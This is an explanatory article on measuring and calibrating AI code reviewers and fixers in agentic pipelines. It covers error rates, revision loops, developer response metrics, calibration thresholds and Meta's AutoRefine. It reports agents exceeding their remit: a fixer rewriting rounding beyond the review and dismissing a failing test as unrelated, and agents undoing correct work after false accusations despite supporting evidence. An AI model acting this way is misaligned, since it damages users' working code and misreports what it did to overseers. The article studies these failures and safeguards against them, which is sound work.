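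Repeated false acceptances have the opposite effect. If the reviewer accepts every wrong answer on 40% of tasks and none on the others, retrying raises the correct share on the hard tasks from 20% to 64%. On the tasks where the reviewer is reliable, it rejects every answer until it gets a correct one, which takes about 11 attempts on average. The overall error rates are the same as before, so a team would need several verdicts per task to tell which case applies.

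Resubmitting an unchanged patch is risky if the reviewer's errors are random. At a 40% false acceptance rate, a wrong patch has a 78% chance of being accepted at least once in three tries. A pipeline should therefore keep the first verdict on a patch unless it has new evidence.

Requiring two reviewers to accept helps less if they make the same mistakes. If two reviewers each accept 40% of wrong changes and their errors are independent, both will accept 16% of them. *Looping Is Not Reliability* (Gao, Yang and Yang, 2026) found a correlation of 0.64 between two Qwen models' acceptances of wrong code, though with a 95% interval from 0.10 to 0.94. At that correlation, the two reviewers in the example would both accept 31%. A DeepSeek model's errors were almost uncorrelated with those of the larger Qwen model, but it was a much worse reviewer.

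### Editing the rejected patch

Coding agents usually revise a rejected patch instead of starting again. In pure resampling, a random false rejection costs only another attempt, but a revision can turn correct code into wrong code. Gao and colleagues describe this with two rates. Let α be the chance that a revision repairs a wrong change, β the chance that it breaks a correct one, and *q* the share of changes that are correct beforehand. One round of revision then alters the correct share by

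(1 − q) × α − q × β

This is negative when *q* is greater than α ÷ (α + β).

In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B had to revise faulty solutions to 30 short Python tasks three times, even when its code already passed the tests. With up-to-date test output, 82.0% of the programs were correct after the first revision, but only 67.3% after the second and 69.3% after the third. The second revision repaired 4 of the 27 wrong programs (α = 15%) and broke 26 of the 123 correct ones (β = 21%). At these rates, revising does net harm once more than about 41% of the programs are correct. When the model received only a pass or fail result, the correct share stayed between 70% and 72%, so further revision isn't always harmful.

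In a review loop, only rejected changes go back for revision, so *q* is the share of rejected changes that are correct. In the original 1,000-change example, the reviewer rejects 200 changes, of which 80 are correct, so *q* is 40%. At Qwen's rates, revising those 200 would repair about 18 wrong changes and break about 17 correct ones. A better agent should get better results. However, Jin and Chen found that a stricter reviewer prompt can greatly increase false rejections, which would raise *q* and make revision less useful.

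Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, tested much stronger models on 116 programming-contest problems. One model wrote a solution. A second model read it and, without running any code, returned either the original or a corrected version.

| Writer | Reviewer | Correct before review | Fixed | Broken | Correct after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.5** | Claude Opus 4.7 | 83 | 26 | 5 | 104 |
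| **GPT-5.5** | GPT-5.5 | 83 | 21 | 6 | 98 |
| **Claude Opus 4.7** | Claude Opus 4.7 | 106 | 3 | 3 | 106 |
| **Claude Opus 4.7** | GPT-5.5 | 106 | 3 | 13 | 96 |

GPT-5.5 fixed 3 of Claude's 10 wrong solutions and broke 13 of its 106 correct ones. At those rates, revision helps only if fewer than 71% of the solutions are correct, and 91% were correct before revision. In the examples the researchers inspected, harmful reviews tended to replace a working design, while helpful ones tended to repair a small part of the solution. The reviewer always had to return a complete program, which probably encouraged rewriting. Xiang and colleagues suggest first asking the reviewer whether to intervene.

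### Imbue's implementer, reviewer and fixer

Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026) reports an experiment closer to a real pipeline. Imbue, an AI company, selected 175 Python tasks from SWE-bench Pro and used subsets for different parts of the study. An *implementer* agent attempted the task, a reviewer commented on the patch, and a *fixer* agent addressed the comments. Each worked in a separate sandbox without the others' conversation history, and the fixer couldn't see the hidden tests.

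The mean score showed no statistically significant change, and in more than 70% of trials the score didn't change at all. The fixers still made edits, some of them useful. One fixer set a missing flag to stop the same information from reloading on every call, a problem that no test checked for. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) also reports many edits that had no effect on test results. Of the 405 SWE-bench Verified patches that passed both before and after review, review changed 86. In a separate comparison on 44 tasks, 32 were correct after ordinary review and 33 without it.

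To measure how often revision breaks working patches, Imbue ran the reviewer and fixer on 15 patches that already passed every test. The reviewer reported issues in eight, and in six of those the only issue reported was too few tests. One of the 15 patches failed after the fixer's changes. With so few patches, the true rate of breakage could be anywhere from about 1% to 30%.

In one of Imbue's examples, a harmless review comment led to a bug. Claude Opus had correctly fixed the way a browser reads colour percentages, and the reviewer asked for regression tests. Claude Sonnet added them but also rewrote the rounding. An existing test then failed, and Sonnet dismissed the failure as unrelated to its changes.

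Imbue calls this *overreach* and found that weaker fixers were more prone to it, especially when they received long explanations.

| Fixer | Average lines changed, full comments | Average lines changed, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| **Opus** | 11 | 9 |
| **Sonnet** | 46 | 19 |

On one task, Sonnet received a full explanation of three quality issues, including a memory leak, and changed 113 lines across eight files. The number of tests the patch passed fell from 16 of 17 to 8. When Sonnet received only a summary, it dealt with the same three issues in four lines, and the patch still passed 16 tests.

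Changing the fixer's instructions also helped. The original prompt told it to fix the identified issues. Imbue tried several versions that let it skip anything it wasn't confident about, and all of them reduced Sonnet's overreach and eliminated its most severe regressions. Opus, which rarely overreached, behaved much the same as before. These were small tests on two projects, but the change has little downside if a person reviews what the fixer skips.

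### Agents that accept false blame

*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian et al., 2026) tests how often agents damage correct work when told it is faulty, as in a false rejection. Its benchmark, CAVE-Bench, has 365 tasks in six domains, including software and infrastructure. In some tasks the agent inherits finished work and records that support the work, and in others it first does and checks the work itself. It then receives a false accusation that doesn't say what to change.

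In one task, a manager blames a correctly installed security certificate for a connection problem. The project's records show why the certificate is there, but only the provider's dashboard, which the agent can't reach, could settle the claim. The agent should leave the certificate alone and ask for evidence. Afterwards, the researchers replay 60 connections, all of which fail if the agent has removed the certificate. They measure damage in every task by replaying fixed events, so the damage rate doesn't depend on a model's judgement.

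False accusations led 14 models running in Claude Code to damage existing work, at rates ranging from 12.5% of runs for Claude Sonnet 5 to 60.1% for MiniMax-M2.7. The rate was 19.7% for Claude Opus 5 and 48.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Weaker models usually accepted the accusation and acted on it. Stronger models often found the evidence supporting the existing work but damaged it anyway, as Opus 5 did in about three-fifths of its damaging runs.

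The harness, the software around the model, also made a difference. Grok 4.5 caused damage in 27% of runs in Claude Code and 43% in OpenCode, while GPT-5.6 Sol stayed between 48% and 50% in all four harnesses. Agents were not reliably better at defending work they had just checked than work they had inherited. They cited the supporting evidence less often for the work they had checked, though average damage was about one percentage point lower.

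These rates probably overstate the danger in ordinary code review. Mao and colleagues deliberately made the accusations impossible to check and often added pressure from a superior or a deadline. A coding agent, however, can usually run the code to test a reviewer's claim. The rates are more relevant when a finding concerns something outside the repository, such as how a partner's system behaves.

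The researchers tested three safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3, in all four harnesses.

| Safeguard | Runs with damage |
|---|---|
| **None** | 42% |
| **An instruction to require new, checkable evidence before undoing verified work** | 13% |
| **A block on destructive actions until the agent cites such evidence or a user confirms** | 12% |
| **The same block, used only when the transcript shows signs of false confession or ignored evidence** | 11% |

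The written instruction is the easiest to adopt and produced most of the reduction. But every accusation in the benchmark was false, so an agent that ignored all criticism would have scored perfectly. The experiment therefore can't measure how many necessary corrections the safeguards would block.

### Keeping the last good version

Gao and colleagues measured both sides of that trade-off for a different guard. Their pipeline saved the last version that had passed a separate set of tests, and replaced it only with a revision that also passed. Without this guard, Qwen2.5-7B broke 13 of 135 correct programs. With it, the model broke none, but it repaired 93 of 135 wrong programs instead of 100. Overall, the pipeline accepted 211 correct programs out of 270 with the guard and 219 without it, so the guard failed the standard the researchers had set in advance. All 13 breakages came from three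 tasks, so the guard's benefit is uncertain.

Saving a good version may be useful even before review. Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026), in *Termination Lag*, tested every version of the patches that coding agents wrote for SWE-bench tasks. Of the runs that reached a correct patch, 1% to 8% (depending on the model and benchmark) ended with a wrong one because of the agent's later edits. Stopping at the first correct patch would have prevented this, but the agent can't see the hidden tests that identify it.

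It also matters which version of the code a finding describes. In another experiment by Gao and colleagues, Qwen2.5-14B received correct programs and test failures from an earlier, faulty version. It broke 34 of the 135 programs, compared with 4 when the test output was current. The smaller model repeatedly restored a bug in a cipher because the old report still described it. A pipeline can prevent this by attaching each finding to a specific commit and rerunning the review if the code has changed.

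Better evidence can also keep reviewers from rejecting correct changes. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, reviewers that received the results of independently run tests rejected none of the correct patches in the core set. However, those tests were the benchmark's official ones, and a team reviewing a new change has to write its own.

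## What developers' responses to review comments can show

In a live pipeline, a team can assess the reviewer by what developers do after each comment, since there is usually no hidden test to score it against. The most common production measure is the share of comments after which the author changes the code. Companies call this the acceptance, resolution or addressal rate, and they calculate it differently.

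### How companies count a response

Atlassian, which runs the code-hosting site Bitbucket, counts a review comment as resolved if the code's author later changes the line it was attached to. By this count, developers resolve 40–45% of comments from its automated reviewer and about 45% of comments from its own engineers. The count is easy to collect because Bitbucket already marks such comments as "outdated". However, *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) warns that authors also change lines for unrelated reasons. The count also misses problems that authors fix by editing a different line.

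*AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (Alenezi, 2026) gives the example of a reviewer who notices that a function accepts negative quantities when it should accept only positive ones. The developer reformats the line, which makes the comment outdated but doesn't fix the bug. A later edit blocks negative numbers but still allows zero. Alenezi built revision histories like this for 441 concerns, and a rule based on outdated lines marked the concern as resolved in 72.9% of the states where it was still present. The programs were small and artificial, so that figure doesn't estimate how often the rule fails at a company like Atlassian.

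Another method counts the discussion threads that people mark as resolved. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) applied it to 54,713 comments on public Python projects. Developers had resolved 72.9% of the threads that Copilot started, 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of Codex's. A thread's status doesn't prove whether anyone fixed the problem. The researchers read 470 unresolved threads in which a developer had replied, and in 114 of them the developer had accepted the advice.

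The form of a comment also affects the resolution rate. In the same data, the best predictor of resolution was whether the comment included an edit that the developer could apply directly. Long and complex comments were resolved less often. A reviewer could therefore raise its rate by writing shorter comments with edits attached, even if it found the same problems.

*CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to compare what a reviewer suggested with what the developer later did. The model lists the suggestions, lists the issues that later commits and comments addressed, and matches the two lists. Experts repeated 125 of the matching decisions and agreed with the model on 85.6% of them. The method doesn't rely on line numbers or closed threads, but it still misses fixes that arrive in a later pull request. Most of the researchers work for Martian, which maintains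 the benchmark, and two work for companies whose automated reviewers the benchmark ranks.

### OpenAI's figures and its rule for posting a comment

In December 2025, Trębacz and colleagues reported that pull request authors at OpenAI changed their code after 52.7% of the Codex reviewer's comments. The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex cloud, OpenAI's hosted coding agent. Of those comments, 46% led to a change, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. OpenAI reported these figures about its own product and didn't say how many comments they cover.

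The researchers take the similar rates as a sign that the reviewer still works when the code comes from the same underlying model. The 7-point gap could mean that more of its comments on agent-written code are mistaken, or that people put less effort into a pull request they didn't write. The rate alone isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

The team's rule for deciding whether a finding is worth showing has this form:

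value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

The team pays the cost of checking whether or not the finding is correct, while the cost of a false alarm is chiefly lost trust. Setting the value to zero gives the lowest probability at which a finding is worth showing:

(cost of checking + cost of a false alarm) ÷ (cost saved + cost of a false alarm)

The invented figures used earlier (60 minutes saved, 10 to check and 20 for a false alarm) gave a threshold of 37.5%. For a style issue that saves only 8 minutes when fixed, the threshold is above 100%, so the reviewer shouldn't mention it even when it is certain the finding is correct. Trębacz and colleagues make the same point about typos in the comments of a personal research notebook.

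Checking an AI comment can take more time in total than it seems because reviewers may check it as well as the pull request's author. In a survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89% of developers said they check whether AI comments on pull requests they review are valid. If the author and one colleague each spend 10 minutes checking, the threshold rises to 50%.

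The average response rate can also hide comments that aren't worth posting. Suppose developers act on 46% of comments overall, but on 80% of one half and 12% of the other, and that they are always right to do so. Using the invented figures for a single reader, comments in the first half save a net 34 minutes each on average, and those in the second half lose about 20. The team would save time by dropping the second half, even though the overall rate is above the break-even rate of 37.5%.

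OpenAI prefers precision in deployment partly because developers may abandon a noisy tool. Another reason is that a deployed reviewer has to infer what the author intended, often from an incomplete description, and many of its false alarms come from wrong inferences. When OpenAI trains a code-writing model, however, its automated checks can use extra information about the task, and no developer has to read each objection. If checking takes no time and a false alarm wastes the equivalent of 5 minutes, the threshold for flagging falls to about 8%, so it makes sense to flag almost anything suspicious.

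Trębacz and colleagues nevertheless advise against using one reviewer for both purposes. A model that learns to satisfy an oversensitive checker may become too cautious or adopt a stilted style, which could make it a worse reviewer for people.

### Why developers reject comments

*Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studied developers' replies to CodeRabbit, a popular commercial reviewer. The study used 31,073 comments that had replies, from 239 public projects between September 2023 and September 2025. Developers accepted 36.4% of the comments, discussed 7.3% with colleagues and rejected 56.3%.

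The researchers labelled 297 replies by hand, and GPT-5.1 labelled the rest after reaching a kappa of 0.74 with the human labels. The table gives the reasons for the 17,500 rejections.

| Reason for rejection | Comments | Share of rejections | Share of all comments with a reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The problem doesn't exist** | 7,570 | 43.3% | 24.4% |
| **The developer chose the weaker design on purpose** | 4,141 | 23.7% | 13.3% |
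| **The developer prefers another style** | 3,204 | 18.3% | 10.3% |
| **Outside the purpose of the pull request** | 1,763 | 10.0% | 5.7% |
| **Someone had already dealt with it** | 822 | 4.7% | 2.6% |

In one case, CodeRabbit warned of an endless loop in code that loads pages of results, and the developer replied that the server determines when there are no more pages. In another, it suggested adding error handling to a function, and the developer replied that error handling had been deliberately left out of the prototype. Both count as rejections, but only the first comment was mistaken.

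The estimate of precision depends heavily on how these reasons are counted. CodeRabbit's precision is 36% if only accepted comments count as real findings. Lin and colleagues class comments rejected over deliberate designs or matters of preference as valid suggestions that didn't suit the developer. Counting those and the discussed comments as real raises precision to 67%. Developers rejected comments about function and comments about maintainability at almost the same rate, about 56%, but they called 35% of the functional comments invalid, compared with 25% of the maintainability comments.

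The labelling rules probably inflate the number of rejections. GPT-5.1 could label a reply as a discussion only if the reply tagged another person, and had to label any reply that was neither an acceptance nor a discussion as a rejection. A developer who asked CodeRabbit to explain a comment would therefore count as rejecting it.

A bigger limitation is that developers replied to only 9% of the 332,693 inline comments CodeRabbit had posted in these projects. Someone who disagrees with a comment has a reason to write back, while someone who agrees may just fix the code. Developers accepted only 3% of all comments if they ignored every one they didn't reply to, but 94% if they fixed the code in response to every one of those. The true share is surely somewhere between, but we can't narrow the range using the replies alone.

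### The author as answer key

DoorDash, the delivery company, objects to judging a reviewer by how developers respond to its comments. This method counts an accepted comment as a true finding and a rejected one as a false finding. It can't count the problems the reviewer missed or the clean code it correctly left alone, because in those cases there is no comment to accept or reject. The counts it does produce are accurate only if the developer's response is always right, and developers also reject comments because they are in a hurry, the fix is too invasive or somebody else owns the code.

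DoorDash's own stated standard for its AI code reviewer was whether engineers change their code (Yarger and Rogal, 2026, *How DoorDash built an AI code reviewer engineers actually listen to*). ZenML's *Building a Production AI Code Review Agent with High Engineer Acceptance* (2026), a secondary summary, gives an acceptance rate of 60.2% for the reviewer's high and critical findings.

Its replacement, DashBench, replays old pull requests through different reviewers. DoorDash started with about 1,000 candidates and reports on 105 cases. Some had real problems that reviewers had found at the time. Others had almost none, and DoorDash included them to test whether a reviewer can leave good code alone. A third group contained changes that DoorDash later reverted or had to fix urgently.

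The labels draw on candidate findings from the original reviews, annotations by the engineers who wrote the pull requests, and verdicts from a language-model judge with tools. Where these disagreed, DoorDash staff examined the evidence by hand and used the result to adjust the judge. They found that engineers missed valid issues, accepted weak claims and misread the context of old changes, even their own. The company doesn't say how often these errors occurred. Staff rechecked only the disagreements, so any mistake that all three sources share remains in the labels.

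DashBench weights problems by severity, so a critical problem counts eight times as much as a low-severity one. In DoorDash's two-stage production reviewer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 looks for suspicious areas and Claude Opus 4.8 investigates them. The table compares this reviewer with a single GPT-5.5 reviewer, using counts calculated from DoorDash's percentages.

| Severity and weight | Known real problems | Found by production reviewer | Found by GPT-5.5 alone |
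|---|---|---|---|
| **Critical, 4** | 40 | 25 | 15 |
| **High, 2** | 136 | 68 | 76 |
| **Medium, 1** | 271 | 145 | 55 |
| **Low, 0.5** | 385 | 198 | 16 |
| **Weighted recall** | | 53.6% | 30.7% |

The production reviewer's weighted total was 4 × 25 + 2 × 68 + 145 + 0.5 × 198 = 480 out of a possible 895.5, or 53.6%. Its weighted precision was 87.0%, compared with 84.1% for GPT-5.5.

Most of the production reviewer's lead comes from the less serious problems. Of the 176 critical and high-severity problems, it found 93 and GPT-5.5 found 91, though the production reviewer did better on the critical ones alone. The production reviewer cost $3.91 per pull request and took 12 minutes, compared with $0.75 and 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. An acceptance rate could not have shown any of this, because it doesn't include missed problems. DoorDash also tested a better set-up, with Kimi K2.6 as the first stage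 and Claude Fable 5 as the second, which reached 65.2% recall and 89.2% precision at a slightly lower cost than the production set-up.

DoorDash chose the 105 cases to be difficult and varied, so these percentages are useful for comparing reviewers on the same cases but don't estimate their error rates on the company's ordinary work.

### Problems that nobody found

The 832 known problems in DashBench are the union of the findings that DoorDash judged to be real. A problem that no reviewer or engineer reported isn't in the total, so missing it doesn't lower a reviewer's recall. If the 105 pull requests contained another 300 such problems, the production reviewer's unweighted recall would be 39%, not 52%. The total also depends on which reviewers take part, since a reviewer that finds 50 previously unreported problems lowers the recall of all the others.

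The Django experiment by Shen and colleagues shows roughly how large this effect can be, because its 55 wrong patches were labelled independently of the reviewers being compared. Opus at medium effort and Haiku at high effort together caught 34 of them. Opus caught 29, which is 85% of those 34 but only 53% of all 55.

Repeated searching finds more issues, but it is hard to know when to stop. CodeReviewBench includes a fixed set of 50 pull requests, for which experts have listed 136 issues. Each time people went through the same 50 again, they found real issues that earlier passes had missed, with no sign of the number levelling off. At least three tools agreed on each of 41 concerns that weren't on the list. All 20 tools also missed the same six listed issues.

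OpenAI's test of recall has the same limitation. Trębacz and colleagues varied how much computation the reviewer could use and counted how many known issues it found. An earlier reviewer had found all the known issues, and people had confirmed them. They point out that the test doesn't measure whether more thinking time helps the reviewer find new problems.

DashBench's reverted changes partly solve this, because the problems in them appeared in production whether or not a reviewer had noticed them. DoorDash doesn't report results for these cases separately.

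### Following the rate over time

A response rate is more useful for detecting a change than for measuring how good a reviewer is. When Atlassian extended its reviewer from a few repositories to all repositories, the share of comments that developers resolved fell from about 40% to 33%. The model that chose which comments to post had been trained on data from only a few repositories. After Atlassian retrained it on data from all repositories, the rate returned to about 40%.

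CodeReviewBench's daily scores, which combine precision and recall, shifted abruptly eight times across six commercial reviewers. Five of the shifts matched updates in the vendors' public release notes. Results on the fixed set of 50 pull requests were available from before and after five of the eight shifts, and in all five cases they moved in the same direction as the daily scores.

The public data also give some indication of which tools are more precise. Experts judged 150 comments without seeing how developers had responded, and across 11 tools their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the precision calculated from developers' actions. Ranking the tools by precision also gave a similar order in the public data and the fixed set. The correlation was again 0.69, though the 95% interval runs from 0.12 to 0.94. When the tools were ranked by the combined score instead, the correlation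 was −0.05. Developers' actions are therefore some evidence of the quality of the comments a tool posts, but much weaker evidence of how many problems it finds.

A change in the rate still needs an explanation, because it depends on the developers as well as the reviewer:

response rate = share real × share of real findings acted on + share false × share of false findings acted on

The rate at which developers act on a reviewer's findings can change even when the reviewer's accuracy doesn't. Suppose 60% of the findings are real, and developers act on 80% of the real ones and 10% of the false ones. The response rate is then 52%. Before a deadline, they might act on only 50% of the real findings and 5% of the false ones, which lowers the rate to 32%. If the team then hands the comments to a coding agent that acts on 95% of the real findings and 60% of the false ones, the rate rises to 81%.

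The last case matters most in agentic pipelines. In Mao and colleagues' experiments, some agents readily undid correct work after false accusations, so an agent's agreement is weak evidence that a comment was right. Human responses are also scarce in these pipelines. More than half of the 518,000 merged pull requests in CodeReviewBench had no human activity after the automated review, and the tools with the least human activity typically ran inside agentic pipelines.

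A team can also raise the rate by posting fewer comments, since findings it doesn't post aren't counted. Lin and colleagues trained a small model to predict which CodeRabbit comments developers would reject. It flagged 87% of the comments that developers rejected, and 68% of the comments it flagged had been rejected. If those figures held at the study's overall rejection rate, using the model as a filter would remove 72 of every 100 comments. The share of posted comments that developers accept or discuss would rise from 44% to about 74%, but the filter would also remove more than half of the comments they would have accepted or discussed.

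Pull requests without comments don't affect the share of comments that developers act on. In OpenAI's data, the Codex reviewer left no comments on 64% of the pull requests that Codex had written. Developers acted on 46% of the comments on the rest, and that figure would be the same however many bugs the uncommented changes contained. Trębacz and colleagues warn teams not to treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety. They also say that fewer merged changes now need follow-up fixes, which would be better evidence about the reviews without comments, but they give no figures.

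## Recalibrating a reviewer from workflow outcomes

A team that has measured its reviewer's errors can move the threshold at which the reviewer accepts a change or rewrite the reviewer's prompt. Moving the threshold takes less work, but it reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other.

### A threshold based on costs

Suppose the reviewer gives each change a probability *p* of being wrong. If accepting a wrong change costs *A* and rejecting a correct one costs *R*, accepting has an expected cost of p × A, and rejecting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × R. The pipeline should therefore accept only when

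p < R ÷ (A + R)

With costs of 20 and 1, the threshold is 1 ÷ 21, or 4.8%. With equal costs it is 50%.

The cost of a wrong rejection depends on whether an engineer or an agent handles it. If a wrong merge takes ten hours to clean up and a wrong rejection takes half an hour of an engineer's time, the ratio is 20 to 1. If an agent handles the rejection at a cost equivalent to three minutes of that time, the ratio is 200 to 1 and the threshold falls to 0.5%. The formula also assigns no cost to rejecting a wrong change. If a person has to read every rejected change at a cost of *H*, the pipeline should accept a change when *p* is below *H* ÷ *A*, which is 5% when *A* is 20 and *H* is 1.

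The rule assumes that *p* is calibrated, but coding models' own estimates can be far off. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had agents estimate the chance that a patch was correct on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. Each agent had read-only access to the code and used the same model as the agent that wrote the patch. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates averaged 73%, but only 35% of its patches were correct. The averages were 61% for Claude Opus 4.5, with 27% correct, and 77% for Gemini 3 Pro, with 22% correct. When Gemini's estimate was close to 100%, only about one patch in five was correct. A pipeline with a 4.8% threshold would have accepted all of those patches. Newer models may be better calibrated, but a team has to check the model it uses.

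### Checking the scores against outcomes

To check a reviewer's calibration, a team groups its labelled changes by the reviewer's stated probability that each is wrong, then compares that probability with the share of changes in each group that turned out wrong.

| Stated chance of being wrong | Changes | Wrong | Observed share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2%** | 500 | 40 | 8% |
| **10%** | 300 | 60 | 20% |
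| **50%** | 200 | 100 | 50% |

With a threshold of 4.8%, the pipeline accepts the first group. The 40 wrong changes produce a loss of 800, while rejecting the whole group would have produced a loss of 460.

*Beyond Confidence* (2026) describes two common summary measures. *Expected calibration error* is the average gap between stated and observed rates, weighted by group size. Here it is 0.5 × 6 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 0, or 6 percentage points. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the change was wrong and 0 if it was correct. Here it is 0.14. *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* (2024) compares this score with that of an unskilled predictor, which gives every change the base rate. With a base rate of 20%, that predictor would score 0.16, so the reviewer's probabilities contain some information, but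 not much.

If the stated probabilities are wrong in a consistent way, a team can correct them with *Platt scaling*, which fits an S-shaped curve from stated scores to observed outcomes. Kaddour and colleagues report that this cut GPT's calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. (On 100 tasks, an error that small probably means they fitted and tested the curve on the same data.) But the curve doesn't change the order of the scores, and GPT's order was poor. GPT scored a correct patch above an incorrect one only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. After scaling, nearly every patch would have a stated chance of failure near the average of 65%, and hardly any could fall below 4.8%.

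Changing the prompt can sometimes improve the order too. When the researchers told the agents to look for bugs before giving an estimate, the same figure for Claude rose from 55% to 64%, though the sample was too small to rule out chance. GPT's figure did not improve, and the bug-hunting reviews cost more than twice as much.

A team that only needs to choose which patches to show people doesn't need calibrated probabilities. *Abstain and Validate* (Cambronero, Tufano et al., 2025) reports that Google's bug-repair agent produced a patch that passed a hidden test in 11% of attempts on 174 bugs. Among patches that a language-model reviewer approved, 29% passed. A strict setting that also skipped bugs that looked too hard raised this to 53% but left more bugs without a patch. One version of the filter keeps patches that score above a chosen percentile, as does Meta's merge gate. A percentile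 cutoff still works if a model update shifts all the scores together, but it keeps the same share of patches even when the whole batch gets worse.

### Choosing a threshold to meet an error target

A team may prefer to set a limit on errors, for instance that no more than 10% of accepted cases should be wrong. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, show how to choose a threshold for this. Their language-model judge predicts which of two chatbot answers people would prefer and abstains when it is too uncertain. For each possible threshold, they count how many judgements on a labelled set the judge would keep and how many of those would be wrong. They then choose the most permissive threshold that satisfies

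(wrong judgements kept + 1) ÷ judgements kept ≤ target

With a 10% target, 100 kept judgements can include at most nine errors, because the calculation adds 1 to the error count to allow for the next, unseen case being wrong. A target of 4.8% requires at least 21 kept judgements with no errors.

The researchers tested four open models on three sets of 2,000 comparisons, repeatedly using half of each set to choose the threshold and half to test it. With a target error rate of 10%, the average error rate among kept judgements was between 9.7% and 9.9%. The share of judgements kept ranged from 25% for the weakest model on one benchmark to 98% for a stronger model on another. Relying on the models' own confidence gave error rates of up to 25%, and tuning the threshold without the added 1 gave rates of up to 12.4%.

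The guarantee holds on average across possible labelled sets, so a team with an unlucky set can still exceed its target. *SCOPE* also measures uncertainty by showing the judge two answers in both orders. This has no equivalent when a reviewer judges a single patch, so a code reviewer would need another uncertainty score. The team would apply the formula only to changes that it might accept.

Such a limit also doesn't count the correct changes that the reviewer rejects. Kwon argues that setting a gate requires knowing the total loss from both kinds of error, which can't be calculated from the error rate among the cases the gate keeps.

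Some targets are out of reach without many rejections. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the smallest share of cases that any method must turn away. For right-or-wrong outcomes, it is

(base rate − target) ÷ (1 − target)

If 20% of changes are wrong and the target is for at most 4.8% of accepted changes to be wrong, a pipeline must reject at least 16% of all changes, even if its reviewer ranks them perfectly. If half are wrong, it must reject at least 47.5%. Real reviewers must reject more because some of the changes they reject are correct.

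These methods assume that future cases come from the same mix as the labelled ones. Kotte tested this assumption by choosing thresholds for open models on one dataset and using them on another, for tasks such as answering questions and finding names in text. The error rate exceeded the 10% target in 14 of 16 transfers, both with a fixed threshold and with one adjusted after each observed error. This was a severe test, since at least 40% of the outputs were wrong in every new dataset. In a milder test with later data from the same source, the fixed threshold missed the target in 15 of 25 cases and the adjusted one in only 1.

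A monitor that also received labels for the outputs it held back met the target in all 16 transfers, partly by holding back anything it couldn't certify. Kotte proves that no method can guarantee meeting the target under arbitrary change if it receives outcomes only for the outputs it releases. A team without labels for rejected code changes faces this limit.

### How AutoRefine rewrites the prompt

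Labels can also guide changes to the prompt, which may help the reviewer tell correct changes from wrong ones. Shahidi, Poon and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRefine*, describe a system at Meta that does this automatically. They all work for Meta, and the results come from its own code and agents. The system works as follows:

1. It collects an outcome for each change, such as whether hidden tests passed or whether the team merged or abandoned it.
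2. A language model called the *teacher* reads everything the reviewer will read, plus the outcome. If it finds evidence for the outcome, it writes an explanation. If not, it abstains, and the change leaves the training set. The teacher can also correct a label that the change clearly contradicts, but it did this for only 2 of 512 merged or abandoned changes.
3. The reviewer judges the remaining changes with its current prompt.
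4. For each disagreement, another model compares the reviewer's reasoning with the label and the teacher's explanation, then proposes edits to the prompt. Every new reason to reject must come with a reason to accept, so that the reviewer doesn't gradually start rejecting everything.
5. A further model call applies the edits within a length limit, and the cycle repeats up to five times.
6. A separate validation set determines which version of the prompt to keep. The teacher never filters this set, so a prompt can't win just by doing well on outcomes that are easy to explain.

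The system measures agreement between verdicts and labels with *Scott's pi* (π), which has the same formula as Cohen's kappa but calculates chance agreement by pooling the verdicts and the labels. If *s* is the share of passes in the pool, chance agreement is s² + (1 − s)². Suppose 72 of the 85 patches in a test set are correct and a reviewer accepts all 85. It agrees with 84.7% of the labels, but *s* is 92.4% and chance agreement is 85.9%, so π is −0.08. A reviewer that accepts everything therefore scores no better than chance, even when most patches are correct.

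### Results with reliable labels

The researchers first used tasks with hidden tests, which gave labels reliable enough for the system to use without a teacher. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the patches, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed them. The reviewer saw the change that Meta's engineers had merged, but not the tests. The final evaluation had 85 tasks, of which 13 were failures.

| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches rejected | π |
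|---|---|---|---|
| **Scores five checks, original prompt** | 50% | 11% | 0.36 |
| **Same prompt, threshold retuned** | 31% | 20% | 0.33 |
| **Scores five checks, rewritten prompt** | 36% | 5% | 0.60 |
| **Verdict only, original prompt** | 62% | 1% | 0.46 |
| **Verdict only, rewritten prompt** | 27% | 10% | 0.54 |

Retuning the scoring reviewer's threshold reduced false acceptances but nearly doubled false rejections, while rewriting its prompt reduced both. Even the best possible threshold for the original prompt, chosen with knowledge of the test results, reached a π of only 0.42. The verdict-only reviewer's improvement mostly exchanged one type of error for the other.

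A reviewer of new work has no merged solution to compare against, so a π of 0.60 is probably too optimistic for an ordinary pipeline. When Shahidi and colleagues removed the merged solution and used the teacher to filter the training labels, the rewritten prompt reached only 0.35 on the validation set and caught 5 of its 13 failures. They had used the same set to select the prompt, so even that figure may overstate the prompt's performance.

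The teacher's abstentions help explain the poor result. When the researchers ran the teacher on the validation set, it kept all 72 passes but set aside 12 of the 13 failures. Its reason was always that the patch looked correct and only the hidden tests revealed the fault. It had also removed most of the failures from the training set, which left the system few wrong patches to learn from.

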